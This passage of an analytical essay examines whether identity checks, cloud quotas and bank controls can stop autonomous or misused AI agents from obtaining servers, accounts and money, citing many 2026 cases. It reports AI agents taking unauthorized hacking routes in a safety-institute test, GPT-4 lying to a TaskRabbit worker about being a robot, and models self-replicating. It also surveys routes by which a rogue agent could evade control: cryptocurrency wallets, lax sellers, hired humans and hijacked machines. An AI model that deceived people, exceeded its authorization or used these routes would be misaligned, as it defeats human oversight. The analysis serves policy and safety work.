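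None of this amounts to opening a bank account, and the UK AI Security Institute's summary describes no attempt to rent or pay for a server. The agents didn't need to, because they were running on the institute's machines at its expense. People had also set their task, and the agents didn't try to break out of their test environment. An agent with nobody behind it would have had to find a way to pay for a server before it could write to anyone.

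The test conditions were also unusual. The institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some attempts, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved when they could have solved it without breaking them. The institute could not tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

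Experts drew different lessons. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents had been asked to hack and did so. She sees a more immediate danger in people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators had not authorized. This disagreement matters less for identity checks, because whether or not the agent had gone rogue, the sign-up process didn't require a real person, and someone reading the code stopped the attack.

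An agent can open accounts on services that ask for an email address and some sign of human behaviour, so the view has to be limited to accounts tied to a legal identity, mostly those that hold or move money. An agent can use the first kind of account to pose as an invented person and approach real people who have bank accounts, but if it hires or deceives one of them, it is no longer acting without human help.

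### Cryptocurrency wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet partly removes the need for a bank. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and they don't need a passport to get one. Xu considers this property fundamental for autonomous agents. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to depend on services that accept cryptocurrency, because agents have such difficulty with banks.

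This convincingly explains where an agent would keep its money, but spending it is harder. A server company that accepts cryptocurrency may still ask for a name, so the agent has to find one that will also rent to a customer it can't identify. If the agent wants ordinary money instead, it will usually have to go through an exchange, and many countries require exchanges to identify their customers.

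The law does not yet deal adequately with wallets that software controls. According to *SoK*, it is unclear who the "customer" is when an agent holds a wallet and makes payments independently, and criminals could exploit this by passing money through chains of agents to hide who ultimately owns it. Qu and colleagues suggest that authorities could freeze or seize an agent's funds, but they note that nobody can disable a wallet in the cryptocurrency protocol. Freezing would therefore work mainly where the money passes through a company that can obey a court order.

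Wallets weaken the view considerably but don't defeat it. An AI with a wallet can avoid the identity checks that every bank has to enforce, so whether it is stopped depends on whether the people selling the servers check identity.

### Companies as legal identities

An agent might also try to use a company's legal identity. A company can hold bank accounts and sign contracts without having a birth certificate. Some American legal scholars have argued that a limited liability company could lawfully continue under a program's control with no human members left.

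Xu is more doubtful, because even shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. Formation papers can be enough to verify the company itself, but since May 2018 a separate FinCEN rule on customer due diligence has also required US banks to identify and verify the people behind most companies that open accounts, including one individual who controls the company. An agent with a company would therefore still need a person to name, or it would have to give a false name and again face the problem of passing as somebody else. A company that already has a bank account could be quite useful to an agent, but if a person set up the company and its account and left them to the agent, that person has already passed the identity check that the agent could not.

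Legislators could change this by giving agents a limited legal status. Qu and colleagues discuss a version in which an agent could be sued or fined and would have to carry insurance or post a bond, so that courts would have something to act against when no responsible person can be found. They warn that people could use full personhood to avoid liability for what their agents do. Legal status would also undo part of the argument from registries, because some agents would then have a record for a bank to find. Whether that weakened the barrier would depend on what an agent had to show to register.

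### Sellers that check little

The objection that some sellers are lax is the hardest to answer, because an agent could buy from them without deceiving anyone. AWS requires a working card, but no general US rule makes sellers do so, and another company might accept a payment that doesn't lead back to a bank. An agent needs only one such seller and can keep looking for one.

A legal duty on cloud companies to check customers' identities would help, though perhaps less than it first appears. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these checks as technically straightforward for a single provider. Coordination is harder, because a customer turned away by one company can spread its purchases across several others, or across countries. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a judgment by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation,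 a US think tank, that such checks are incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules.

Another proposal is to register the agents. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), lawmakers would set a minimum registration requirement for a class of agents, and any copy an agent made of itself would need to obtain computing power, payment and data through transactions governed by the scheme's rules. The rules could make a legal person liable for unregistered copies and require registered agents to report any they found. Sellers could then check whether an agent is registered, which would be a better test than whether its card works. The scheme would do little about sellers outside it, and a rogue agent would look for those sellers.

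### Is buying computing power easy to stop?

People who worry about AI have argued about this purchase for years. In a May 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie argued that the field was neglecting agents that could copy themselves and adapt in the wild, and called for a nonproliferation treaty. Part of the discussion that followed was about whether anyone could stop such agents from renting chips.

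One sceptic thought that an agent of roughly human ability would live on the fringes of society, evading people who wanted to shut it down. Once it was spending large sums, it would have to fool the police and everyone else who noticed. The sceptic conceded that it might be hard to stop an agent from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. If governments could agree to slow down AI development, they could presumably also agree to restrict the supply of chips to rogue agents.

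Others in the discussion thought this underestimated how ordinary the purchase is. Companies rent out machines with eight H100 chips to all sorts of customers, and authorities would have to control that whole market. Many chips around the world are already untracked. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. One participant said they had rented three such machines the week before without any identity check. This is one anecdote, and the customer was a person who presumably had an ordinary way to pay, but it is consistent with the lack of any general legal duty to check customers' identity.

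The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The main defender of the "hard to stop" position expected that the world could keep rogue agents away from most of the chip supply, and that they would not get 5% of all chips or as many as a well-funded company. This person claimed only that shutting down every rogue agent might be difficult, even with a concerted effort. Qu and colleagues similarly conclude that control by cloud companies and governments affects "prevalence, not existence".

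This is more reassuring if a dangerous agent needs a lot of computing power. One participant's rough estimate spread a very large model, with about ten terabytes of files, across 20 of the eight-chip machines, or 160 chips. At an illustrative price of one dollar per chip per hour, the agent would have to pay $3,840 a day. Even a relaxed seller would probably question a new customer with no history and a bill that size. A smaller model might fit on one machine and look like any other customer's project. Identity checks therefore seem to work better against the largest models than against small ones, at least until hardware gets cheaper or large models get more compact.

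Another argument from the discussion is that identity checks could matter even if some rogue agents get around them. Companies with verified accounts can run the same kinds of agents and sell the same services, so competition should push prices down toward the cost of the computing power. A rogue agent that pays extra to sellers who don't check identity, and regularly loses machines when someone finds it, has higher costs and may not be able to make a profit. This is a good reason to expect few self-supporting agents in honest work, but a much weaker reason to expect few in fraud and theft, where income doesn't depend on offering a competitive price.

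An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't need an account, so identity checks can't stop it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have copied themselves this way onto simple test targets. Such an agent still has to get past the machines' security and find enough machines with the memory to run a large model.

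## The view that identity checks do little where a person takes part

A fraudster who wants an agent to rent servers for fake banking sites can open the cloud account in person and give the agent the login. On this view most misuse works the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. An identity check establishes whether an identifiable person or company stands behind an account.
2. In misuse, somebody can pass that check. It may be the misuser, or another person whose identity the misuser can borrow, buy or steal.
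3. Once somebody has passed the check, an agent can use the account without passing it again.
4. Supplying the identity costs the misuser little in money, effort or risk.

So an agent's own inability to pass an identity check adds little difficulty to misuse.

The first premise is close to a definition. Criminal cases support the second fairly well, and anyone who has seen an agent work in a signed-in browser will grant the third. The claim about cost is the weakest premise. It is plausible for someone who needs one account and doesn't expect the police to look at it, but much less plausible for someone who needs a thousand accounts or would go to prison if investigators connected them to one.

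The argument shows only that using an agent gives a fraudster no extra identity problem to solve, not that identity checks are useless against fraudsters. Fraudsters had to get past these checks long before they had agents, and the checks presumably still stop them as well as they did then.

### A misuser with an account of their own

Between December 2025 and August 2026, a single Claude subscriber built much of a national surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, with Claude doing most of the engineering, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards and writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number without requiring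 a court order.

Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests a stolen or borrowed identity, so the consultant may well have signed up like any other customer. A stricter identity check would probably have made little difference, because it would have established who the consultant was, and a consultant with a government client can supply identity documents. Anthropic banned the account once it found out, but by then the intelligence service was running the system on its own machines with a different AI model, so the ban didn't affect the system.

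Criminals seem able to get cloud accounts too. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker, suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used ten servers rented from AWS to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left there by mistake. AWS requires a payment card and a phone number at sign-up. Those requirements didn't stop this hacker, but Anthropic doesn't say who supplied the card and number, so it's unclear how the hacker got past them.

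Attackers in the same group of cases also stole companies' API keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim had opened the account behind that key, so the AI provider's records would have listed the victim as the customer. Stealing a key is in some ways easier than opening an account under a false name, because the thief skips the sign-up.

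### A willing accomplice

North Korea's remote IT workers have the same problem as an AI agent with no credentials. Many of them can do a programmer's job at an American company, but no such company could lawfully hire them under their own names, so they need someone else to pass the identity checks.

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged two Americans and others over a North Korean remote work scheme. Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that one of the Americans, from Pennsylvania, allegedly lent his name and a fraudulent driver's license so that a remote worker could get a job. The other, from Texas, allegedly kept employers' laptops running at his home under various names and received about $190,000 from five employers. Prosecutors say that the two men and ten people in China held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025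 and collected about $3 million. No court has yet tested these accusations.

If the charges are right, the Pennsylvania man gave his own name, while the group used stolen or invented identities for other jobs and filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 victims of identity theft. Unlike a stolen name, an accomplice can answer a follow-up question or turn up in person, but he also wants money and may talk to the police.

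Accomplices can also supply the accounts used to run AI. In July 2025 IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, warned that Americans were helping North Korean workers to buy access to AI models and background-check services, attending online interviews for them and setting up front companies. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a group that used AI in job interviews and kept its company laptops in an American home. This fits the argument well, because the AI helps with the skilled parts of the job and the American provides an address and a name.

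### A person who is paid or deceived

Some helpers know little about what they are helping with. According to Otto, the FBI says better detection has led North Korean workers to pay US citizens to sit interviews, take drug tests, log in to accounts and keep laptops running. The workers look for people who are short of money. In July 2026, several governments described a similar trade in IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). People in third countries provide images of their identity documents, which the workers use to register on freelance sites. Others receive the wages in their own bank accounts, pass the money on and keep part as a fee. One job can therefore involve one person's identity document and another's bank account, while a third person does the work.

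AI operators hire people in a similar way. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were Claude playing a character, although the studio advertised them as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI profiles, and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers took the live video calls that Claude couldn't, which made the AI profiles more believable.

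The workers contributed their faces and social media accounts rather than their legal identities. The studio got access to Claude through resellers and throwaway accounts. The workers must have realised that some of the conversation was artificial, since another AI model offered them replies to choose from, but they may not have known how much of the service was fake.

The best-known case of an AI asking a person for help is older and less relevant to identity checks. In a test that OpenAI described in March 2023, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This was an early sign that a model could deceive someone into helping, but GPT-4 only needed someone to read a distorted image, and the worker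 didn't have to attach their name to an account.

### Websites where agents hire people

GPT-4 had to use a website built for human customers. Since February 2026, agents have been able to use RentAHuman, a site built for them. The startup investor Y Combinator lists it as a marketplace where AI agents "coordinate and pay people to do real world work". An agent can search for workers, post a task and arrange payment without opening a web page. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks.

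For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 public task listings on the site on 20 February, 99 of which had come through the channels meant for software. That doesn't prove that an agent acted alone, since a person can also use those channels or tell an agent what to post. Some listings do look automated. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart.

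The median pay was $25 per worker. Most tasks were harmless or merely odd, but two researchers who labelled the listings independently agreed that several would help someone get around an identity check:

- Eight listings asked workers to create accounts. Most wanted email and internet phone accounts at $12 to $15 each, and one offered $150 for every verified account on a financial platform.
- Four asked someone to stand in for another person professionally. The most explicit wanted a native English speaker to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile, at $60 an hour.
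- Five paid $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who signed up with financial or cryptocurrency companies through a referral link and completed the identity check.
- One offered $60 for help with one-time login codes.

The $150 listing, which drew 35 applicants, is the closest match to the case of the freelancer who opens a cloud account for an agent. In the referral listings, the worker probably keeps the account and the poster collects a referral bonus, so the person who passes the identity check is a real customer, though with an unusual reason for signing up.

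Workers can't easily tell who they are working for. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all that used the software channels. In one automated scheme, workers had to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, with no indication of what the answers were for.

The study is better evidence of supply and demand than of completed crimes. Its figures for finished work conflict, but workers had filled at most a few percent of the roughly 12,000 places on offer. It covers a single website in its first two weeks, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the measurement on other sites and over a longer period before generalising about how common such requests are. The requests predate RentAHuman, which adds a way for software to make them. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30%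 of the jobs on one large freelance site involved abuse such as bulk account creation.

An autonomous rogue agent with some cryptocurrency could post the same listings as a fraudster. The argument about misuse therefore also applies to rogue agents that can pay, which weakens the case for relying on identity checks to stop them.

### Deterrence

The best reply to the argument is that identity checks still hinder misuse, even though a misuser can usually find someone to pass them. Passing a check ties a person's name to the account, which may deter people, gives investigators a place to start and makes it harder to hold many accounts at once.

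A person who lets others use their name can be punished severely. In April 2026 a US court sentenced two Americans to 108 and 92 months in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 100 employers, according to HR Dive. Sentences like these should make accomplices harder to find and more expensive. They do much less to deter the workers, who are mostly in North Korea, China and Russia.

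It is hard to know how many people the checks deter, because threat reports and indictments describe only those who went ahead, not those who gave up when asked for a passport. The most useful evidence is probably the FBI's observation that better detection led North Korean workers to pay Americans for help, which suggests that checks made the scheme more expensive without ending it. Prosecutors have brought several cases since 2024, but the scheme has continued. CrowdStrike, a security company that assisted the investigation, expects the latest raids to have only a limited effect.

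Deterrence also depends on the person believing that the work is illegal and that someone might prosecute them. The consultant in Bamako was working for the state, so he or she had little to fear from the Malian police.

### Tracing

An identity check leaves a record that investigators can use later, even if the bank or cloud company suspected nothing at the time. The record may include a name, a copy of a document, a phone number and a payment history. In September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). The North Korean workers needed laptops at American addresses to look like American employees, and agents could search those addresses with a warrant.

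Enforcement tends to stop at the helper, though. Both people arrested in the October case were Americans. Prosecutors also charged Chinese and North Korean nationals, but an indictment does little against someone in a country that won't extradite them.

Sometimes the paperwork behind a verified account doesn't lead to a real person or company. Indra (2025), in *We bought a verified bank account online. Financial institutions should be terrified*, describes buying a business account that had already passed a financial company's identity checks. The seller handed over the logins and the documents used to open the account. The documents were all forged, and the company named on them wasn't in the official business register. The account's phone numbers, logins and payments might still have given an investigator leads.

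This was a single purchase, and Indra works for Resistant AI, which sells software for detecting forged documents. But the purchase shows a weakness in the reply. A check helps with tracing only if it catches forgeries, and a search of a public register would have caught this one.

### The price of many accounts

If a single bought identity costs a few hundred dollars, the price won't stop a serious criminal. Whether the cost matters for larger operations depends on how many accounts they need, what each one costs and how often they must replace accounts that companies close. It also depends heavily on the kind of check.

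Criminals can buy phone-verified accounts, which take only a texted code to open, and legally verified accounts, which are supposed to belong to an identifiable person or company, but the prices of the two are very different.

University of Cambridge researchers tracked phone verification for more than 500 online platforms from July 2024 to July 2025 in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). A verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, according to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

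For accounts that have passed a full identity check, Indra gives an average price of about $350, more than a thousand times as much. Group-IB, another security company, found that similar accounts at European payment firms for freelancers were selling for $300 to $700. Both companies sell fraud protection, so they have some interest in making the problem look serious, but low prices would do that better than high ones.

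For the number of accounts, Anthropic's report offers a real example. It accuses the Chinese AI company Moonshot of secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Suppose an operation wants to keep N accounts open for m months, and companies close a share r of them each month:

```
accounts bought = N × (1 + r × m)
total cost      = accounts bought × price per account
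```

The published prices come without a replacement rate, so the table assumes that the operation loses half its accounts every month for six months. At that rate, it has to buy four times as many accounts as it uses at any one time.

| Accounts open at once | Accounts bought in six months | Cost at $0.26 each (phone-verified) | Cost at $350 each (legally verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about $1 | $1,400 |
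| 100 | 400 | $104 | $140,000 |
| 5,380 | 21,520 | about $5,600 | about $7.5 million |

Phone verification is cheap at any of these sizes, though attempts don't always succeed. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. But even if every account took five attempts and the buyer paid for all of them, the largest operation would spend less than $30,000. This estimate excludes payment cards and whatever else the accounts need.

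Legal verification makes a real difference to the larger operations. The $7.5 million depends on the assumed rate of account closures, and would fall to $1.9 million if companies never closed an account or rise to about $13 million if they closed all of them every month. A well-funded company could still pay that, but most fraudsters couldn't.

A buyer might run out of verified accounts to buy before running out of money. In a month of monitoring, Resistant AI counted more than 150,000 offers of verified accounts at more than 3,000 companies, an average of about 50 offers per company. Some offers may cover several accounts, and others may be repeats or scams. Still, someone who wanted 20,000 verified accounts at one company would probably have to create most of them.

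The cost of identities hardly matters for a single account. The alleged North Korean scheme earned about $3 million from some 70 employers, or roughly $43,000 per employer. A worker who expects to earn that much from one job can easily spend $1,400 on identities.

The Cambridge figures also give some evidence that stricter rules raise prices. Phone verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia. The researchers attribute these prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification, but they can't separate the two causes. On many platforms, a buyer can also use a British number instead. WhatsApp and Telegram are partial exceptions because other users can see which country a number comes from.

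Checks also differ between companies in the same country. *Following the Fraud*, a British study of Lloyds Bank data, found that digital banks and other newer payment companies received a disproportionate share of transactions from known money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Weaker checks could explain this, but so could faster payments or younger customers.

### What the checks still contribute

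A limit on the number of accounts works only if companies notice when one identity is used too often. The governments' July 2026 alert lists two relevant warning signs: several accounts opened with the same identity document, and an account holder whose name doesn't match the bank account receiving the wages. A company that keeps no copy of the document, or never compares it with those from other accounts, will miss the repeated document. Companies rarely compare records with each other, so a person may be able to use one document at each of them.

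Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when an account appears to be reselling access to Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. According to its help page, an outside company collects an identity document and a selfie. Because the check applies only to suspicious accounts, most customers never have to take it, but someone running thousands of fake accounts might have to pass it repeatedly.

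So far the operators have often recovered quickly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Anthropic also shut down a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. Its operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities. These networks used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and false names, so their recovery is better evidence about weak sign-up checks than about strict ones.

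A strict identity check would have little effect on misuse that needs only one account, and AI makes this kind of misuse more powerful because one person can now do work that used to take a team. The dating studio's 4,700 characters needed no identities of their own because they existed only inside the studio's apps. If the studio had run them on another company's dating site that required a document and a selfie for every profile, the studio would have had to find 4,700 people.

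An identity check mainly gives investigators a name when a consultant misuses a single subscription, and it may discourage someone who has reason to fear the police. Neither effect depends on whether the customer or the customer's agent was typing. The checks do most to prevent misuse that needs many legally verified accounts, such as reselling access to AI models or moving stolen money through many banks.

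## The view that the check has moved from opening an account to using it

An identity check can make it expensive to hold thousands of accounts, but it doesn't stop an agent from working in an account that someone opened years ago. On a third view, this matters less than it seems, because the agent now has to get past account-use controls. These are safeguards that apply after an account is open, such as a spending limit, a request for confirmation or a search for unusual payments.

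The best evidence for this view came in October 2026, when several large US banks announced that they were turning away agents sent by their own verified customers. How far the view holds more generally depends on whether a bank's controls work only when it notices an agent, or apply to whoever is using the account.

### Why an agent can look like the customer

When a customer clicks "pay", the bank's server receives the request along with the session cookie, the connection's internet address, and technical details such as the browser's version and screen size. The bank can compare these with the customer's earlier visits. Some banks also record how quickly a customer types and how the mouse moves. The comparison is good at catching thieves, who may have a stolen password but rarely have the customer's laptop and home internet connection.

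It is less good at catching an agent that the customer has let in. What the bank can observe depends on where the agent runs:

| What the bank can observe | Customer | Thief with the password | Agent in a cloud browser | Agent in the customer's own browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Device | Familiar | New | New | Familiar |
| Internet address | Home or work | Somewhere else | Usually a data center | Home or work |
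| Typing and mouse movement | The customer's usual pattern | A stranger's pattern | Often too fast or too regular | Often too fast or too regular |

Agents whose browsers run in the cloud, such as Muse, resemble thieves, so banks' existing fraud checks will probably catch many of them. An agent in a browser extension differs from the customer only in its typing, which is weak evidence because a developer can slow the agent down and genuine customers can also look automated. Password managers fill in forms instantly, and someone who navigates with a screen reader may not move a mouse.

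Even when a bank detects an agent, it may have difficulty telling whether the customer authorized the agent or the agent gained access some other way, according to a bank executive quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios report.

Banks also have to be careful about blocking suspected agents because almost everyone who logs in is a person. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day, 1,000 of them by agents, and its detector catches 95% of agent logins and wrongly flags one human login in 1,000. The detector would flag 950 agent logins and about 10,000 human ones, so more than nine in ten flagged logins would come from people. Any search for something rare has this problem, and it gives banks a reason to ask a flagged user for more proof instead of refusing the login.

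### Controls that apply to whoever is logged in

A bank can demand extra confirmation before a risky step, such as paying someone new. An agent can often enter a texted code without the customer, but it usually can't complete an approval in the bank's app that requires a fingerprint. The request is most useful if it shows what the customer is approving. European rules require banks to display the amount and the payee when they ask a customer to authenticate an online payment, and the approval is void if either changes. A customer who expected to pay €50 and sees €500 has a fair chance of noticing if they read the screen.

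Payment limits are cruder, but they work even when no one is watching the account. A limit of $500 a day stops a single payment of $2,000, whether the customer, an agent or a thief requests it, but not four payments of $500 on four different days. Many banks let customers raise their own limits online, and an agent in the account may be able to do the same, so the protection a limit gives depends on what proof the bank requires to change it.

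Fraud monitoring compares each payment with the customer's habits and with known fraud. A new payee, an unusually large amount or an unfamiliar country makes a payment more suspicious. This helps catch thieves, who need to send the money somewhere new. An agent's mistakes can look more ordinary. If it pays the right electricity company twice, the monitoring software is unlikely to flag the second payment. Monitoring is more likely to catch someone moving stolen money through a verified account, because banks look for money that arrives and leaves within minutes, whether a person or an agent makes the payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives them more time to investigate.

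The last resort is to withdraw access, which also locks out the customer unless the agent has its own token. Some banks are preparing for this on a large scale. Mills describes "day after" planning, in which banks work out how to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly.

### Cloud and phone accounts

Cloud companies use quotas to limit what an account can run. AWS sets them by region and type of machine, and a new account's quota for the most powerful chips is often zero until the customer asks for more. An agent with a newly opened account may therefore be unable to start a single large machine, while one using an AI company's account has whatever quota that company has built up. An agent with broad enough permissions can also request a higher quota.

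Billing limits are weaker than they sound, because a budget on the big cloud platforms sends an alert by default and doesn't cap spending. The owner can set the alert to shut machines down, but the billing data behind it arrives late, and AWS updates that data at most three times a day. If an agent started 20 eight-chip machines at an illustrative price of one dollar per chip per hour, and the alert came 12 hours later, the bill would be $1,920. A company could easily absorb that loss, and 12 hours on 160 chips might be all the agent needed.

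Phone companies' most important control is the check they make before transferring a number. Banks and cloud companies text one-time codes to customers, so an agent that could transfer a customer's number to another SIM card would receive them. Phone companies commonly ask for a PIN or other proof before a transfer, and some let customers lock their number. The security of a bank that texts codes therefore depends partly on its customers' phone companies.

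### What four firms restricted in October 2026

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent", according to Hong (2026) in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. A spokesperson said that the bank refuses access when it detects an outside agent using a customer's credentials. An agent that the bank doesn't detect therefore still gets in.

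Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab described similar limits in the same week. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarises the two banks' policies, drawing on the Financial Times and Bank of America's interview with CNBC. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, described his firm's policy, as reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026).

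| Firm | What it blocks | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that use a retail customer's login | Data sharing that the customer approves, through open-banking companies |
| Citigroup | Outside agents that log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain open-banking companies |
| Bank of America | Outside agents that move money out of consumer accounts without a person's approval | Reading balances through authorized connections |
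| Charles Schwab | Unapproved agents that log in as a client, and any agent that tries to move money | Approved connections that read balances and research; some clients also trade through AI models |

Open banking provides most of the read-only access. The customer approves a connection, and a company such as Plaid then fetches balances and transactions with a token instead of a password. Budgeting apps have used it for years, and Muse uses Plaid for the same purpose. So a customer whose bank blocks Muse at the login page may still be able to share the balance with Muse. The banks object to agents that use a person's login or move money, but not to agents that only read account data.

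Schwab's approved route uses a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. Schwab operates the server, so it decides what a model can request. Wurster said that clients already trade through AI models and that this is growing, so the firm's policy is not quite "read-only". It allows trading but does not let AI models move money out of the firm.

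Other companies have set different limits on agents. The broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but users have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals.

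The rules for read-only access are also unsettled. US law gives consumers a right to their own financial data and defines "consumer" to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Banks and financial technology companies have fought over who counts as a representative and whether banks may charge for the data. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported in August that experts expected one side or the other to sue over the fees in the regulator's next version of the rule. Even a generous version would give an agent the right to information but not to make a payment.

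### How often banks catch an agent

Schwab has given the clearest number. Wurster told financial advisers on 28 October that the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab blocks an agent called Muse dozens of times a week.

Wurster takes the low number to mean that few clients want to hand their logins to agents. He may be right, since a few dozen attempts a week is very few for an agent with Muse's millions of users. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises. An agent in a client's own browser might never appear in the figures, and a client whose agent failed once may not have tried again. PYMNTS found that 37% of people who use AI heavily treat it as their main tool for managing money, although someone can do that by typing figures into a chatbot, without sharing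 a login.

The evidence from other banks is vaguer. Mills, citing unnamed sources, reports that major banks had detected agents in customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission, and that some agents had contacted call centers. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, while the bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

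The word "rogue" causes much of the confusion, because Wurster uses it for agents that log in on a client's behalf without Schwab's approval. Most of these agents are presumably doing what a client asked, so the number of blocked logins is not evidence of how common autonomous rogue agents are.

### Security, liability or cheap deposits?

The banks give security and liability as their reasons. An outside company may be holding customers' passwords, and its agent may make mistakes or follow a criminal's instructions. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks had already warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Hong mentions a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a crime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations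 and take more than 600,000 card records. That gives banks good reason to worry about criminals' agents, but little evidence about the risk from customers' own agents.

Bank of America said it would keep its restriction while it worked out who is ultimately responsible for a payment that an AI authorizes. Wurster gave a similar reason, according to 金融界's Chinese news report *划清界限* (2026), saying that neither the firm nor the client controls these outside agents and that nobody knows who would have to pay if something went wrong.

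Banks also have money at stake, because they profit from lending out the cash that many customers leave in checking accounts paying almost no interest. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, compared with a national average of 0.1% for checking accounts. At those rates, $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

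According to Albu, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That is more an upper bound than a forecast, since companies and households need to keep some of this money at hand to pay bills. But paying 3% on even a quarter of the deposits would cost about $12 billion a year.

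According to Albu, US lenders have been telling regulators they are concerned that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, thinks this worry is greatly exaggerated because better rates have been available for years and savers can already switch online, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because many savers didn't bother to switch, and an agent would remove the effort.

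A block on moving money fits either motive, because it prevents both mistaken payments and deliberate switches to better accounts. Other evidence is mixed. The banks still let agents read balances, so an agent can tell its owner how much interest they are missing. But JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own service for sweeping up idle cash, and Schwab has its own AI assistant, Charley, so neither firm objects to automation that it controls. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, which suggests that the security case is more than an excuse, though regulators also have reasons to worry about a sudden loss of deposits.

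Once somebody settles the liability question, the transactions that banks first let agents make should reveal more about what the banks feared. A bank worried mainly about mistakes could start with transfers between accounts in the customer's own name, where an error would usually cost the customer little. Those transfers could also move deposits to another bank, so a bank worried mainly about losing deposits would first allow payments to other people, such as a plumber.

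### The case for letting customers choose

Agent developers argue that customers should be able to decide who handles their affairs. Plaid's announcement of its connection to Muse describes guidance based on "the financial information they choose to share". Meta would not comment to Hong on what more blocking would mean for Muse, and pointed instead to Poppy, a protocol it is developing with Sierra, an AI customer service company. Sierra says Poppy covers how an agent "identifies itself", gets the customer's consent and deals with a company. Sierra's examples range from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage.

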